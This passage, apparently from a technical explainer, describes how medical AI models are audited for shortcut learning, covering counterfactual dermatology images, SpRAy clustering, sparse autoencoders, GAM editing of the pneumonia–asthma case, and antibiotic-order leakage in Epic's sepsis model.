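The team confirmed the effect of pinkness by digitally shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope photographs, changing nothing else, and recording each classifier's output. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the generated images had suggested. The largest average fall in DeepDerm's output was 0.17. Different lighting or another camera could produce a similar colour shift.

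Darker surrounding skin was harder to explain. It could come from a shadow, a camera setting or the patient's skin tone, and a model that used any of these might treat patients with dark skin unequally. The researchers changed the brightness of the photographs, but the results depended heavily on how they did it, so the audit could not confirm this serious concern.

### How a generator can mislead

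The dermatology audit was based on a published generator that sometimes changed features the classifier did not use. Suppose photographs of dark lesions often contain a ruler, but a classifier uses only the lesion. A generator that learns what "malignant" photographs usually look like may darken the lesion and add a ruler. The darker lesion changes the classifier's output, but a person comparing the pictures could attribute the change to the ruler.

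DeGrave traced the fault to the discriminator, the part of the generator that enforces realism. The team redesigned it so that training would encourage only changes that affected the classifier's output. The colour test supports the redesign for one cue. The team could not reliably edit most other cues separately, including pigment networks, so the evidence for those depends more on the generator.

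A generator can also fail to show a cue. Such generators handle large changes of shape poorly, so the audit could have missed a classifier's reliance on lesion size. The audit also provides little evidence about rare objects such as stitches, or about cues that matter only in combination. The frequency of a change does not measure its influence, since a dermatologist may not notice a faint change that strongly affects the output. The two dermatologists also often differed in how frequently they reported the same feature.

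### Information that a network holds but may not use

Before generating or editing images, developers often train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict a suspected cue from a network's embeddings, as Badgeley and colleagues did with the scanner model. A successful probe shows that the embeddings encode the cue, but not that the network uses it to make its diagnosis.

A model can encode a cue without using it. For example, a model's embedding might consist of two numbers, h₁, which measures lung opacity, and h₂, which is 1 for men and 0 for women. If the disease score is 3h₁ + 0h₂, a probe can read the patient's sex perfectly from h₂, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the score. If the score is 3h₁ + 2h₂, the probe gives the same result, but the model scores men 2 points higher than women with the same lung opacity.

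In the COVID-19 study, the researchers trained the same kind of network to predict patients' sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. It predicted both with an AUROC of at least 0.949 on internal and external images. DeGrave judges that the COVID-19 models probably used both cues, but this test shows only that they could have. The swap experiments gave stronger evidence of use because they changed the models' outputs.

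In the best-known case of unexpected encoding, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). On chest radiographs, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on data from other hospitals. Obvious proxies for race could not account for this. Body mass index alone, for instance, predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55. The networks could still predict race from separate regions of the body and from images filtered to remove fine detail or broad structure. DeGrave's thesis notes that physicians are not known to perform this task and that how the networks do it remains unclear.

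The finding means that an imaging model can infer a patient's race even when the record omits it, though a model trained to find a disease does not necessarily use race. A tester cannot easily check this by intervention, because nobody knows which pixels to change.

### Changing how strongly the attribute is encoded

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) proposed changing the model's training instead of editing the images. They mainly studied age, which is difficult to edit in a radiograph and is also a genuine risk factor for many diseases.

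The method trains a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, which share most of their layers. The update to the shared layers follows the combined gradient

∇L_disease + λ∇L_age

where each L is the loss for one output. A positive λ encourages the shared layers to encode age more strongly. A negative λ pushes them to discard information about age, and λ = 0 leaves only the disease task. Training with a range of values yields a series of models that differ in how much they encode age.

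To measure how strongly each trained model encodes age, the tester freezes the shared layers, trains a new age predictor on their embeddings and records its error. The tester also measures unfairness, which is how much the model's error rates for the disease change with patients' age. If models that encode age more strongly are consistently less fair, this is evidence that the unfairness comes from a shortcut. If fairness stays about the same while the encoding changes, the unfairness probably has another cause. For example, the disease may be harder to see in older patients, or their labels may be less reliable.

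This approach tests a model's use of an attribute more directly than a single probe does, but the tester needs records of the attribute and has to train many models. It tests a training procedure rather than one finished model. Forcing a network to discard age may also remove genuine signs of disease that change with age, so the tester has to check that the models still diagnose well. A shortcut that harms all ages equally would not show up as unfairness.

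Brown and colleagues applied the test to radiology and dermatology. They found evidence of shortcuts in some tasks, but also cases in which a shortcut was not responsible for a model's unfairness. In those cases, removing age information from the network would not have addressed the cause.

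## Can the inside of a network be searched for shortcuts?

Pasting a tag into an image, or retraining a network to encode age more strongly, tests a cue that somebody has already identified. To find others, developers can compare how a network processes thousands of images and look for patterns that stand out. A person then examines a few patterns instead of thousands of heatmaps.

### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

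Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. It groups the heatmaps of a whole dataset, and it revealed a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe SpRAy's steps and test how well it works.

The first step is to compute a heatmap for every image, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the network's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. A neuron i receives this much from a neuron j in the next layer:

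Rᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to j's input. If j has a relevance of 6 and two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to its input, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

The second step measures how similar each pair of heatmaps, hᵢ and hⱼ, is:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

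The setting σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, two maps at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.88, and two at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01.

The third step, spectral clustering, turns these similarities into a few coordinates per image. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of its row sums, the algorithm computes

L = I − D⁻¹S

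and takes the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every image. If the heatmaps fell into two groups with no similarity between them, all images in a group would get identical coordinates. Real groups are less distinct, but images with similar heatmaps still end up close together, and a clustering algorithm or a two-dimensional plot can show the groups.

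Finally, a person looks at images from each group. In the two-hospital example, the heatmaps in one group might highlight the corner with the tag, and those in another might highlight the lungs.

Comparing pixels works only if the cue appears in about the same place each time. Testers can avoid this restriction by clustering the relevance of neurons inside the network. A neuron that responds to rulers can have high relevance wherever the ruler appears.

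### How well SpRAy separates a known cue

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify which images carry a cue, because many correction methods need that information. They trained small networks on five kinds of images in which a cue correlated with the label. Most tests used 1,000 images, and in the hardest version only ten images in each class went against this correlation. They then compared SpRAy's groups with the true groups.

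The table shows the share of images in each SpRAy group that belonged there. "Rare" groups are those that break the pattern, and each cell lists the figure for one class, then the other.

| Images | Cue | Rare groups | Common groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | Background brightness | 100%, 82% | 100%, 100% |
| Smiling and unsmiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | 20%, 58% | 99%, 99% |
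| Healthy and cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | No usable groups, 73% | No usable groups, 100% |
| Ovarian follicles at two stages | Follicle size | 76%, 63% | 87%, 97% |
| Blond and other hair | Gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |

The 20% means that SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the rare group when only six of them belonged there, and it missed the other four that did. The follicle data were an exception to the design because they were naturally imbalanced and had much larger rare groups.

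Group size does not explain all the failures. Another version of the tissue data had 250 healthy images from each hospital, yet only 71% and 65% of the images in SpRAy's two groups belonged there, compared with about 50% for guessing. The colour difference between the hospitals' images is often faint, which may be why the groups overlapped.

Some of SpRAy's failures may have been discoveries of shortcuts that the researchers had no labels to check. In one version of the tissue data, it picked out images with a black bar across part of the picture, which appeared only in images of healthy tissue. On the hair photographs, it often grouped people by background colour instead of by gender. Such groups would be useful to a team searching for unknown cues but a distraction to one that needs to label a particular cue.

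The results also depended on a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They tried different layers of the network and many other settings, and they knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results. They also couldn't choose settings by how sensible the heatmaps looked, because clear heatmaps sometimes gave poor groups and unclear ones good groups.

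Ten exceptions among 500 images of a class is a severe test. In the chest-drain example, a fifth of the pneumothorax patients had no drain, which would give SpRAy many more cases to group. The poor result on gender is more worrying for medicine, where many cues combine subtle features.

### Looking for unusual images and unusual neurons

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extends the cycle of finding and correcting shortcuts from *Reveal to Revise*. The search can examine either the images or the network's neurons. Both versions begin with a table that has one row per image and one column per neuron, where each entry is the neuron's relevance to the prediction for that image.

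Comparing rows, as SpRAy does, shows which images the network handles similarly, while comparing columns shows which neurons matter for the same images. If several neurons mattered mainly for photographs with rulers, their columns would be similar and form a cluster away from the rest. The tester plots the rows or columns in two dimensions, looks for outlying clusters, and opens the images for which the clustered neurons are most relevant.

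The researchers tested the search on four medical datasets. Some cues were already in the data, and others they planted in one class:

| Dataset | Task | Existing cues | Planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Classify skin lesions | Plasters, rulers, skin markings, reflections | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir | Detect disease in endoscopy images | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of diseased cases |
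| CheXpert | Detect an enlarged heart | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
| PTB-XL | Classify heart conditions from electrocardiograms | None studied | Constant signal for one second in one lead, in 50% of cases with a thickened left ventricle |

Clustering ordinary heatmaps of melanoma images revealed the black circle, which was always in the same position, but not the rulers, whose heatmaps were scattered across the plot. Clustering the relevance of internal neurons revealed both. Comparing the neurons themselves revealed rulers, white hair and a bluish tint.

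A very common cue can escape a search for outliers because it looks normal. Half the electrocardiograms from patients with a thickened ventricle had the planted signal. These recordings formed a tight cluster that did not look unusual, although the neurons that responded to the signal did stand out. For common cues, Pahde and colleagues recommend prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which describe each of the main ways a network reaches a diagnosis, including the typical ones. PCX clearly identified use of the planted signal as one of these ways.

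The extra brightness in the radiographs was hard to recognise from the neurons but easy to find by clustering images. The researchers report detecting every cue they considered, though no single method detected them all. They knew what they had planted, so the experiment shows that the cues were visible in the plots but not how often a team without that knowledge would notice them.

### From a few examples to a labelled dataset

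An outlying cluster usually contains only some of the affected images. To find the rest, Pahde and colleagues train a concept activation vector h on the images found so far, as TCAV does for a concept that a person has chosen. They then give every other image x a score

s(x) = h · a(x)

where a(x) is the image's embedding at one layer. If h = (0.8, 0.6), an image with the embedding (5, 1) scores 4.6 and one with (1, 2) scores 2.0, so a person would inspect the first image sooner. The person corrects the labels of the highest-scoring images, the program fits a new vector to the corrected labels, and the two steps repeat until the labels stop changing.

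On test images, vectors generally ranked the affected cases better than the best single neuron did. Vectors from layers near the output could detect pacemakers, but those from early layers could not. The ranking also revealed missing labels, since some of the highest-scoring images without a "ruler" or "pacemaker" label did contain the object.

This could reduce the work of labelling cues such as chest drains. But a high score, like a successful probe, shows only that the embedding encodes the cue. Pahde and colleagues also describe a version that scores images by relevance instead of activation, which ties the ranking more closely to the prediction.

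The same vector can produce a heatmap showing where the cue is in an image. The networks responded mainly to the edge of the black circle, so the heatmap covered little of the area a person would have marked.

### Separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as chest drains and the edges of ribs. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding a as a much longer list of features f, of which only a few are active for any image, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list:

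f = max(0, W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without the penalty, the features could be as mixed as the original neurons. The penalty favours features that each represent something that recurs across images, such as a drain, because most images then need only a few active features. A tester can look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what it represents.

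Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire applied this to chest radiographs in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They used a sparse autoencoder on CheXpert to identify spurious concepts automatically, then trained a classifier with a penalty for relying on those concepts. They report that in a test where a cue was confounded with the diagnosis, accuracy in the group where the model does worst (worst-group accuracy) reached its ceiling.

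This is promising because the correction would probably have failed if the chosen features had missed the cue. But worst-group accuracy measures only the corrected classifier, which could score well even if the search had also flagged some harmless or medically valid features, as long as the classifier didn't need them. Testing the search itself would require comparing each flagged feature with labels for the cue, image by image.

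### Why single detectors raise false alarms

Some hospitals can obtain a model's embeddings but not its internal layers, for example because the vendor runs the network on its own servers. The software package in *SHORTKIT-ML* is designed for this situation. The tester supplies an attribute, such as sex or race, and the package runs several detectors to check whether the embeddings reveal that attribute beyond what the diagnosis explains. It does not search for cues that the tester hasn't named.

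To measure false alarms, the researchers generated random embeddings for two groups and shifted some of the numbers by a known amount δ, measured in standard deviations. When δ was 0, the groups did not differ, so any response from a detector was a false alarm. Three of the 12 detectors gave false alarms every time. One looks for a direction that separates the groups, another looks for small sets of numbers that are sufficient for a prediction, and the third compares how often a classifier gives each group a positive result. Two more always gave false alarms on longer embeddings, one at 256 numbers or more and the other at 512, possibly because longer embeddings offer more chances for two groups to differ by luck.

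Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree removed the false alarms at every length tested. The rule caught shifts of 0.5 and above but missed the weakest, δ = 0.2, which only five detectors flagged. On these artificial data, three detectors always responded and four never did, so the rule in effect required four of the other five to agree.

The researchers then tested embeddings of real chest radiographs, this time with 13 detectors. On 2,000 images from CheXpert, six to eight detectors flagged sex, depending on the network that produced the embeddings, and six or seven flagged age and race. Without the three detectors that always respond, three to five of the remaining ten flagged sex, and three or four flagged age and race. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Beth Israel, five or six of the 13 flagged sex and five flagged age and race.

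The evidence for sex is strong despite these moderate counts. A simple probe could separate male from female patients in MIMIC-CXR almost perfectly using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network specialised for chest radiographs.

The evidence for race is much weaker. Five detectors flagged it in the same embeddings, but three of those always respond. A fourth gave false alarms on all random embeddings of 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's have 768. That leaves one clustering method. The researchers suggest that race is encoded in a more complex form that probes miss. This is possible, since Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can learn to predict race from chest radiographs, but these embeddings may contain less information about race than the images do.

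Counting detectors also hides other differences. For every network, exactly the same detectors flagged both age and race, although the two attributes have little in common. The researchers attribute this to the fixed thresholds, which reduce each result to yes or no.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A model may use different cues for different patients. Suppose a hospital prints its tag at the top left of most radiographs but at the bottom right of those from its emergency department. A heatmap averaged over all patients would show both corners faintly, but not which patients each corner affects.

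*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for such cases. The tester has to name an attribute, such as the hospital, but does not need to know what in the image reveals it. The method uses two extra networks. One learns to predict the attribute. The other, which serves as a reference, learns to predict the disease from data in which the attribute is roughly balanced.

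For each image, the program computes a heatmap from the model under test and from both extra networks. It divides each heatmap into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. Call the three lists of ranks u for the tested model, v for the attribute network and w for the reference. The shortcut score is

ρ = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

where û and v̂ are the ranks that a linear regression would predict from w. A high score means that the tested model and the attribute network emphasise the same squares to a degree that the reference does not explain. In the example, the reference would have little reason to emphasise the tag, so agreement on the tag's corner would raise the score.

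The program calculates how much each square contributes to the score. It does the same for a second score, which measures agreement between the tested model and the reference, and then clusters the images by both patterns of contributions. This could separate images with a tag at the top left from those with a tag at the bottom right.

Achara and colleagues applied the method to five datasets, including CheXpert, ISIC 2019 and the tissue images that Delzer and Bender used. They found several distinct patterns within a dataset, with different error rates. A risk score based on these patterns could be used to find subsets of images that contained a large proportion of the model's errors, so a reviewer could check those images first.

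The method depends on heatmaps, which Clark and colleagues found can highlight a bright object whether or not the network uses it. Comparing three networks on the same image may cancel some of this effect, because all three heatmaps should highlight a bright tag. But a square also raises the score if both networks rank it lower than the regression predicts, so a marked square may be one that neither network relied on.

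### Deciding that a feature is spurious

Pahde and colleagues warn that an outlier may be a valid diagnostic strategy that the network rarely uses. The bluish tint in the melanoma images, for example, could come from the camera or the lighting if it covers the whole photograph, but dermatologists regard blue-white areas within a lesion as a possible sign of melanoma. The software can find the neurons that respond to blue, but someone who knows the disease has to look at the images and decide which kind of blue they detect.

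For this reason, Pahde and colleagues recommend that developers and medical experts examine the findings together. The experts judge whether a feature has a valid connection to the disease, and the developers can explain how the image reached the network and what processing might have changed it.

Some clusters will look ordinary even to an expert, as the two kinds of breast scan in *SpurBreast* would. The team can still check each cluster against the recorded scanner, hospital and date. If nearly all the images in a cluster come from one machine, that machine becomes the next cue to test by intervention.

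## How are models built on patient records debugged?

The inputs to a model built on patient records are named variables, such as age, temperature, a blood test result or the time of a drug order. Testers can list every input and, with some kinds of model, see exactly how each one changes the prediction. When the inputs are the pixels of a radiograph, testers have to work out which patterns the model has learned.

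Named inputs can still mislead a model, because a hospital record describes what staff did as well as how ill the patient was. Doctors order a test because they are worried, and treatment changes the outcome that the model is learning to predict. The missing-value indicators in Drenkow and colleagues' intensive-care audit are one example of inputs that reflect what staff did.

### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

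In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system that learned if-then rules produced this one:

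HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors on the project nevertheless thought pneumonia patients with a history of asthma probably did die less often than others. These patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective enough to more than offset their higher risk. A model could correctly predict that they would survive, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might send them home without the care that had kept them alive.

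Asthma affects a patient's risk, so it is not a spurious cue in the way a hospital tag is. But the data show how patients fared with the care they received, and the hospital needs to know how they would fare without it. An ordinary test set would not expose the fault, because its asthma patients had received the same intensive care. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

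The team knew how to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, for example by removing the variable or retraining without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have appeared to be at low risk because they had received intensive treatment. The team used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

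### Reading and editing an additive model

Logistic regression gives each variable a single weight, so the predicted risk can only rise steadily or fall steadily with age. A *generalized additive model* (GAM) replaces the weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

For an outcome such as death, E[y] is the predicted probability, and g converts it to log odds. β₀ is the baseline, and each f is a curve that training fits to one variable. Caruana and colleagues centre every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A value above zero raises a patient's predicted risk, and a value below zero lowers it. They also use an extended version that adds terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, and a user can view each term as a heatmap.

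A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. For a patient with both, if the temperature adds exactly 1 and no other feature contributes, the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30%. If a history of asthma then subtracts 0.3, the total becomes −1.15 and the predicted risk falls to 24%. Setting the asthma term to zero brings the predicted risk back to 30%.

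Caruana and colleagues trained such a model on one of the original project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 variables. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the curves showed two more that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly because these patients too had received earlier or more intensive care.

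The curve for heart rate revealed a fault in the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but no patient had a recorded value in that range. Apparently, the dataset stored all normal and missing heart rates as 0.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves without writing code. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line or delete its effect. Another tool makes the smallest change that stops the curve from falling, or from rising. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's performance for all patients, for those in the selected range or for a chosen subgroup. It also logs each edit, which users can explain or undo.

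Two physicians on the research team tried it. One used it on a model, trained on records from 26,564 children, that predicted whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped at body temperatures between 39.4 and 40 °C. The dip had no clear physiological cause, and the team suspected that doctors had delayed treatment to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

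With the other physician, the team edited the pneumonia model to set the effect of asthma to zero and remove a sudden drop in risk after age 100. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the age edit affected 28 people and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, so a team that checked only that number could easily miss an edit that harmed a small group.

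Setting the model's asthma term to zero gives these patients an average predicted risk, although their risk without intensive care is probably above average. Researchers cannot estimate the right value from the records because so few asthma patients went without that care. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative and say it needs further experiments. They also tested the program with seven data scientists, who edited a model of loan repayment and disagreed about whether one curve needed correcting. Neither the case studies nor this test measured whether edited models are safer for patients.

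### The risk of editing one curve

Variables in a patient record often overlap. A patient with asthma may also have a record of wheezing, and the training procedure can split the benefit of early treatment between the two in many ways. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations, and that adding or removing a variable and retraining would change some of the other variables' curves.

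Suppose that early treatment lowers the log odds of death by 0.6 for patients with both asthma and wheezing, and the model assigns −0.3 to each condition. Deleting the asthma effect leaves half the error. If the developers instead remove the asthma column and retrain, the wheezing effect might grow to −0.5 and contain most of the error. A reviewer looking for an asthma effect would then find nothing wrong.

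Editing one curve can also introduce errors if another curve was offsetting it. Suppose that almost everyone who wheezes has asthma, and the model gives wheezing +0.5 and asthma −0.4. The total of +0.1 may be about right even though neither value makes sense separately. Setting only asthma to zero would raise these patients' predicted odds of death by about half. If the model also has a term for asthma combined with another variable, the editor has to check that term too.

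GAM Changer has a panel that helps users find such overlaps by comparing the patients affected by an edit with the whole dataset and listing the variables that differ most. For the edit to ages over 100, it showed that most of the affected patients were women. The panel does not adjust the related curves, so editors should review those curves together and compare total predictions before and after the change.

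### When the record gives away the diagnosis

*Leakage* occurs when an input gives away an answer that the model is supposed to work out for itself. In sepsis prediction, the input might be an antibiotic order, which shows that a doctor already suspects an infection. The following invented case uses a model that raises an alert at a score of 6:

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | The patient's temperature and pulse are slightly raised | 4 |
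| 10:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and an antibiotic | |
| 10:20 | The model recalculates the score, now with the orders in the record | 9 |
| 10:55 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis | |

The model's alert came 35 minutes before the patient met the formal criteria, but 20 minutes after the doctor placed the first order. If testers count only scores from before that order, the highest is 4, and the model missed the case.

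The gap between 10:00 and 10:55 is realistic. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians ordered antibiotics a median of 55 minutes before patients met the sepsis criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who read descriptions of real cases recommended antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset time set by Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis.

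Unlike reliance on a hospital tag, leakage from antibiotic orders can go undetected in external validation, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. Testers can find it by comparing the time of each prediction with the time of each order.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis-prediction model from Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records. The first version was a form of logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

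Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of the cases.

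In the University of Michigan article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the discrepancy. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and defined its onset as the moment a clinician intervened. It had therefore trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The model also used antibiotics as an input.

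Kamran and colleagues measured how much the result depended on timing. They took the highest score from each of 77,582 hospitalisations and changed the cut-off after which they ignored predictions:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
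| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. Before any of these orders, the model did no better than chance. Leakage probably explains much of the drop, but an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within about five hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. The longer stays gave patients without sepsis more chances of a high score, which may have lowered the AUROC in the second row.

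Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. When the researchers ignored predictions made after clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on leakage.

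The labels may still contain some leakage. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had received antibiotics and a culture, so it missed any cases that doctors never treated. The alerts were also live and may have prompted some of those orders, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

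A preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reports a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston. They used Epic's general version without local adjustment. With one score per hospitalisation, the AUROC was 0.86. When they tested each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62. The hourly analysis produced 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with six in the first analysis.

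The hourly analysis is closer to what a nurse or doctor experiences, and it compares only patients at the same point in their stay. Most sepsis occurred within 12 hours of arrival, when alerts were also most common, so a model can score higher in an analysis that pools all hours by recognising new arrivals. In the two-hospital example, a model could similarly score higher by recognising which hospital a patient was in.

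### What SHAP values describe

Developers cannot read a large collection of decision trees curve by curve, so they often explain such models with *SHAP values*. These give each input variable a share of the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. The method adds the variables in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

Suppose a sepsis model has two inputs, temperature and an antibiotic order, and its average prediction is 10%. For one patient, knowing only the temperature raises the prediction to 20%, knowing only the antibiotic order raises it to 30%, and knowing both raises it to 50%. The antibiotic order adds 20 points if it is considered first and 30 if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is the average, 25 points. The temperature adds 10 or 20, so its SHAP value is 15. The two values add up to the 40-point rise.

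The 25 points correctly show that the model relies on the antibiotic order, which could alert a developer to leakage. They do not mean that the antibiotic gave the patient sepsis or that cancelling the order would lower the risk. Similarly, a negative SHAP value for asthma would accurately describe the pneumonia model, but a doctor who took it to mean that asthma protects the patient could make a dangerous decision.

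Correlated variables complicate SHAP values too. To calculate a prediction without a variable, the software must fill in a value for it. If it draws the value at random from other patients, it may create impossible combinations, such as a newborn with an adult's weight. If it draws a value that fits the patient's other data, a variable that the model doesn't use can get a nonzero SHAP value because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

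### Should high-stakes models be readable from the start?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones instead. A simplified explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must be wrong for some patients, and the user may not know which ones. Rudin also argues that when the inputs are meaningful variables, a carefully built interpretable model often performs about as well as a black box.

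The pneumonia results support Rudin's view that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. So do Caruana and colleagues' results on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their additive model scored 0.783, and the best black-box model scored 0.784. But the additive model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to review carefully, so the researchers illustrated it with the six most important terms for each of three patients. On a task where a black box is clearly more accurate, a hospital would have to weigh the extra patients it helps against faults that nobody can see. Some critics of Rudin's position would rather rely on evidence about patient outcomes.

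Epic's two versions show that a simple formula is not enough. The first was a logistic regression, which is easy to interpret if its weights are public, but it was proprietary. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the Michigan researchers raised concerns about its opacity. The second version is harder to interpret and performed better everywhere. Complexity may not have caused the improvement, because Epic also addressed earlier faults in the method and allowed local adjustment.

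Rudin's case is harder to make for images. A curve for one pixel would be meaningless, because the same pixel may show lung in one radiograph and rib in the next. Her group has developed networks that compare parts of an image with examples from the training data, so that a user can see which example each part resembled. However, the network measures resemblance using its own embeddings. Two patches of lung might match because both show pneumonia or because both came from the same scanner, and the user could not tell which from the pair of pictures.

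## How are language models and image-and-text models debugged?

A *language model* produces text in response to text, such as a reply to a patient's message. An *image-and-text model*, or vision-language model, accepts images as well as text, so a user can show it a radiograph and ask what is wrong. The companies that make the best-known models usually let outsiders send them questions online but do not release the parameters or disclose the training data.

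That rules out many of the tools in the earlier sections. G-AUDIT needs the training data, while gradients, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders need access to the network's internals. Open-ended answers are also harder to score than probabilities, because two examiners may disagree about whether "pneumonia cannot be excluded" is a correct reading of a radiograph. Testers therefore rely mainly on changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

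These models also generate words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A tester has to measure this variation before judging how an edit to the question affects the answer. If repeating 100 questions unchanged alters four answers and editing them alters ten, the edits probably account for only about six of the ten changes.

To make scoring easier, most studies use *benchmarks*, which are published sets of questions with known answers, often multiple-choice.

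### Removing or swapping the image

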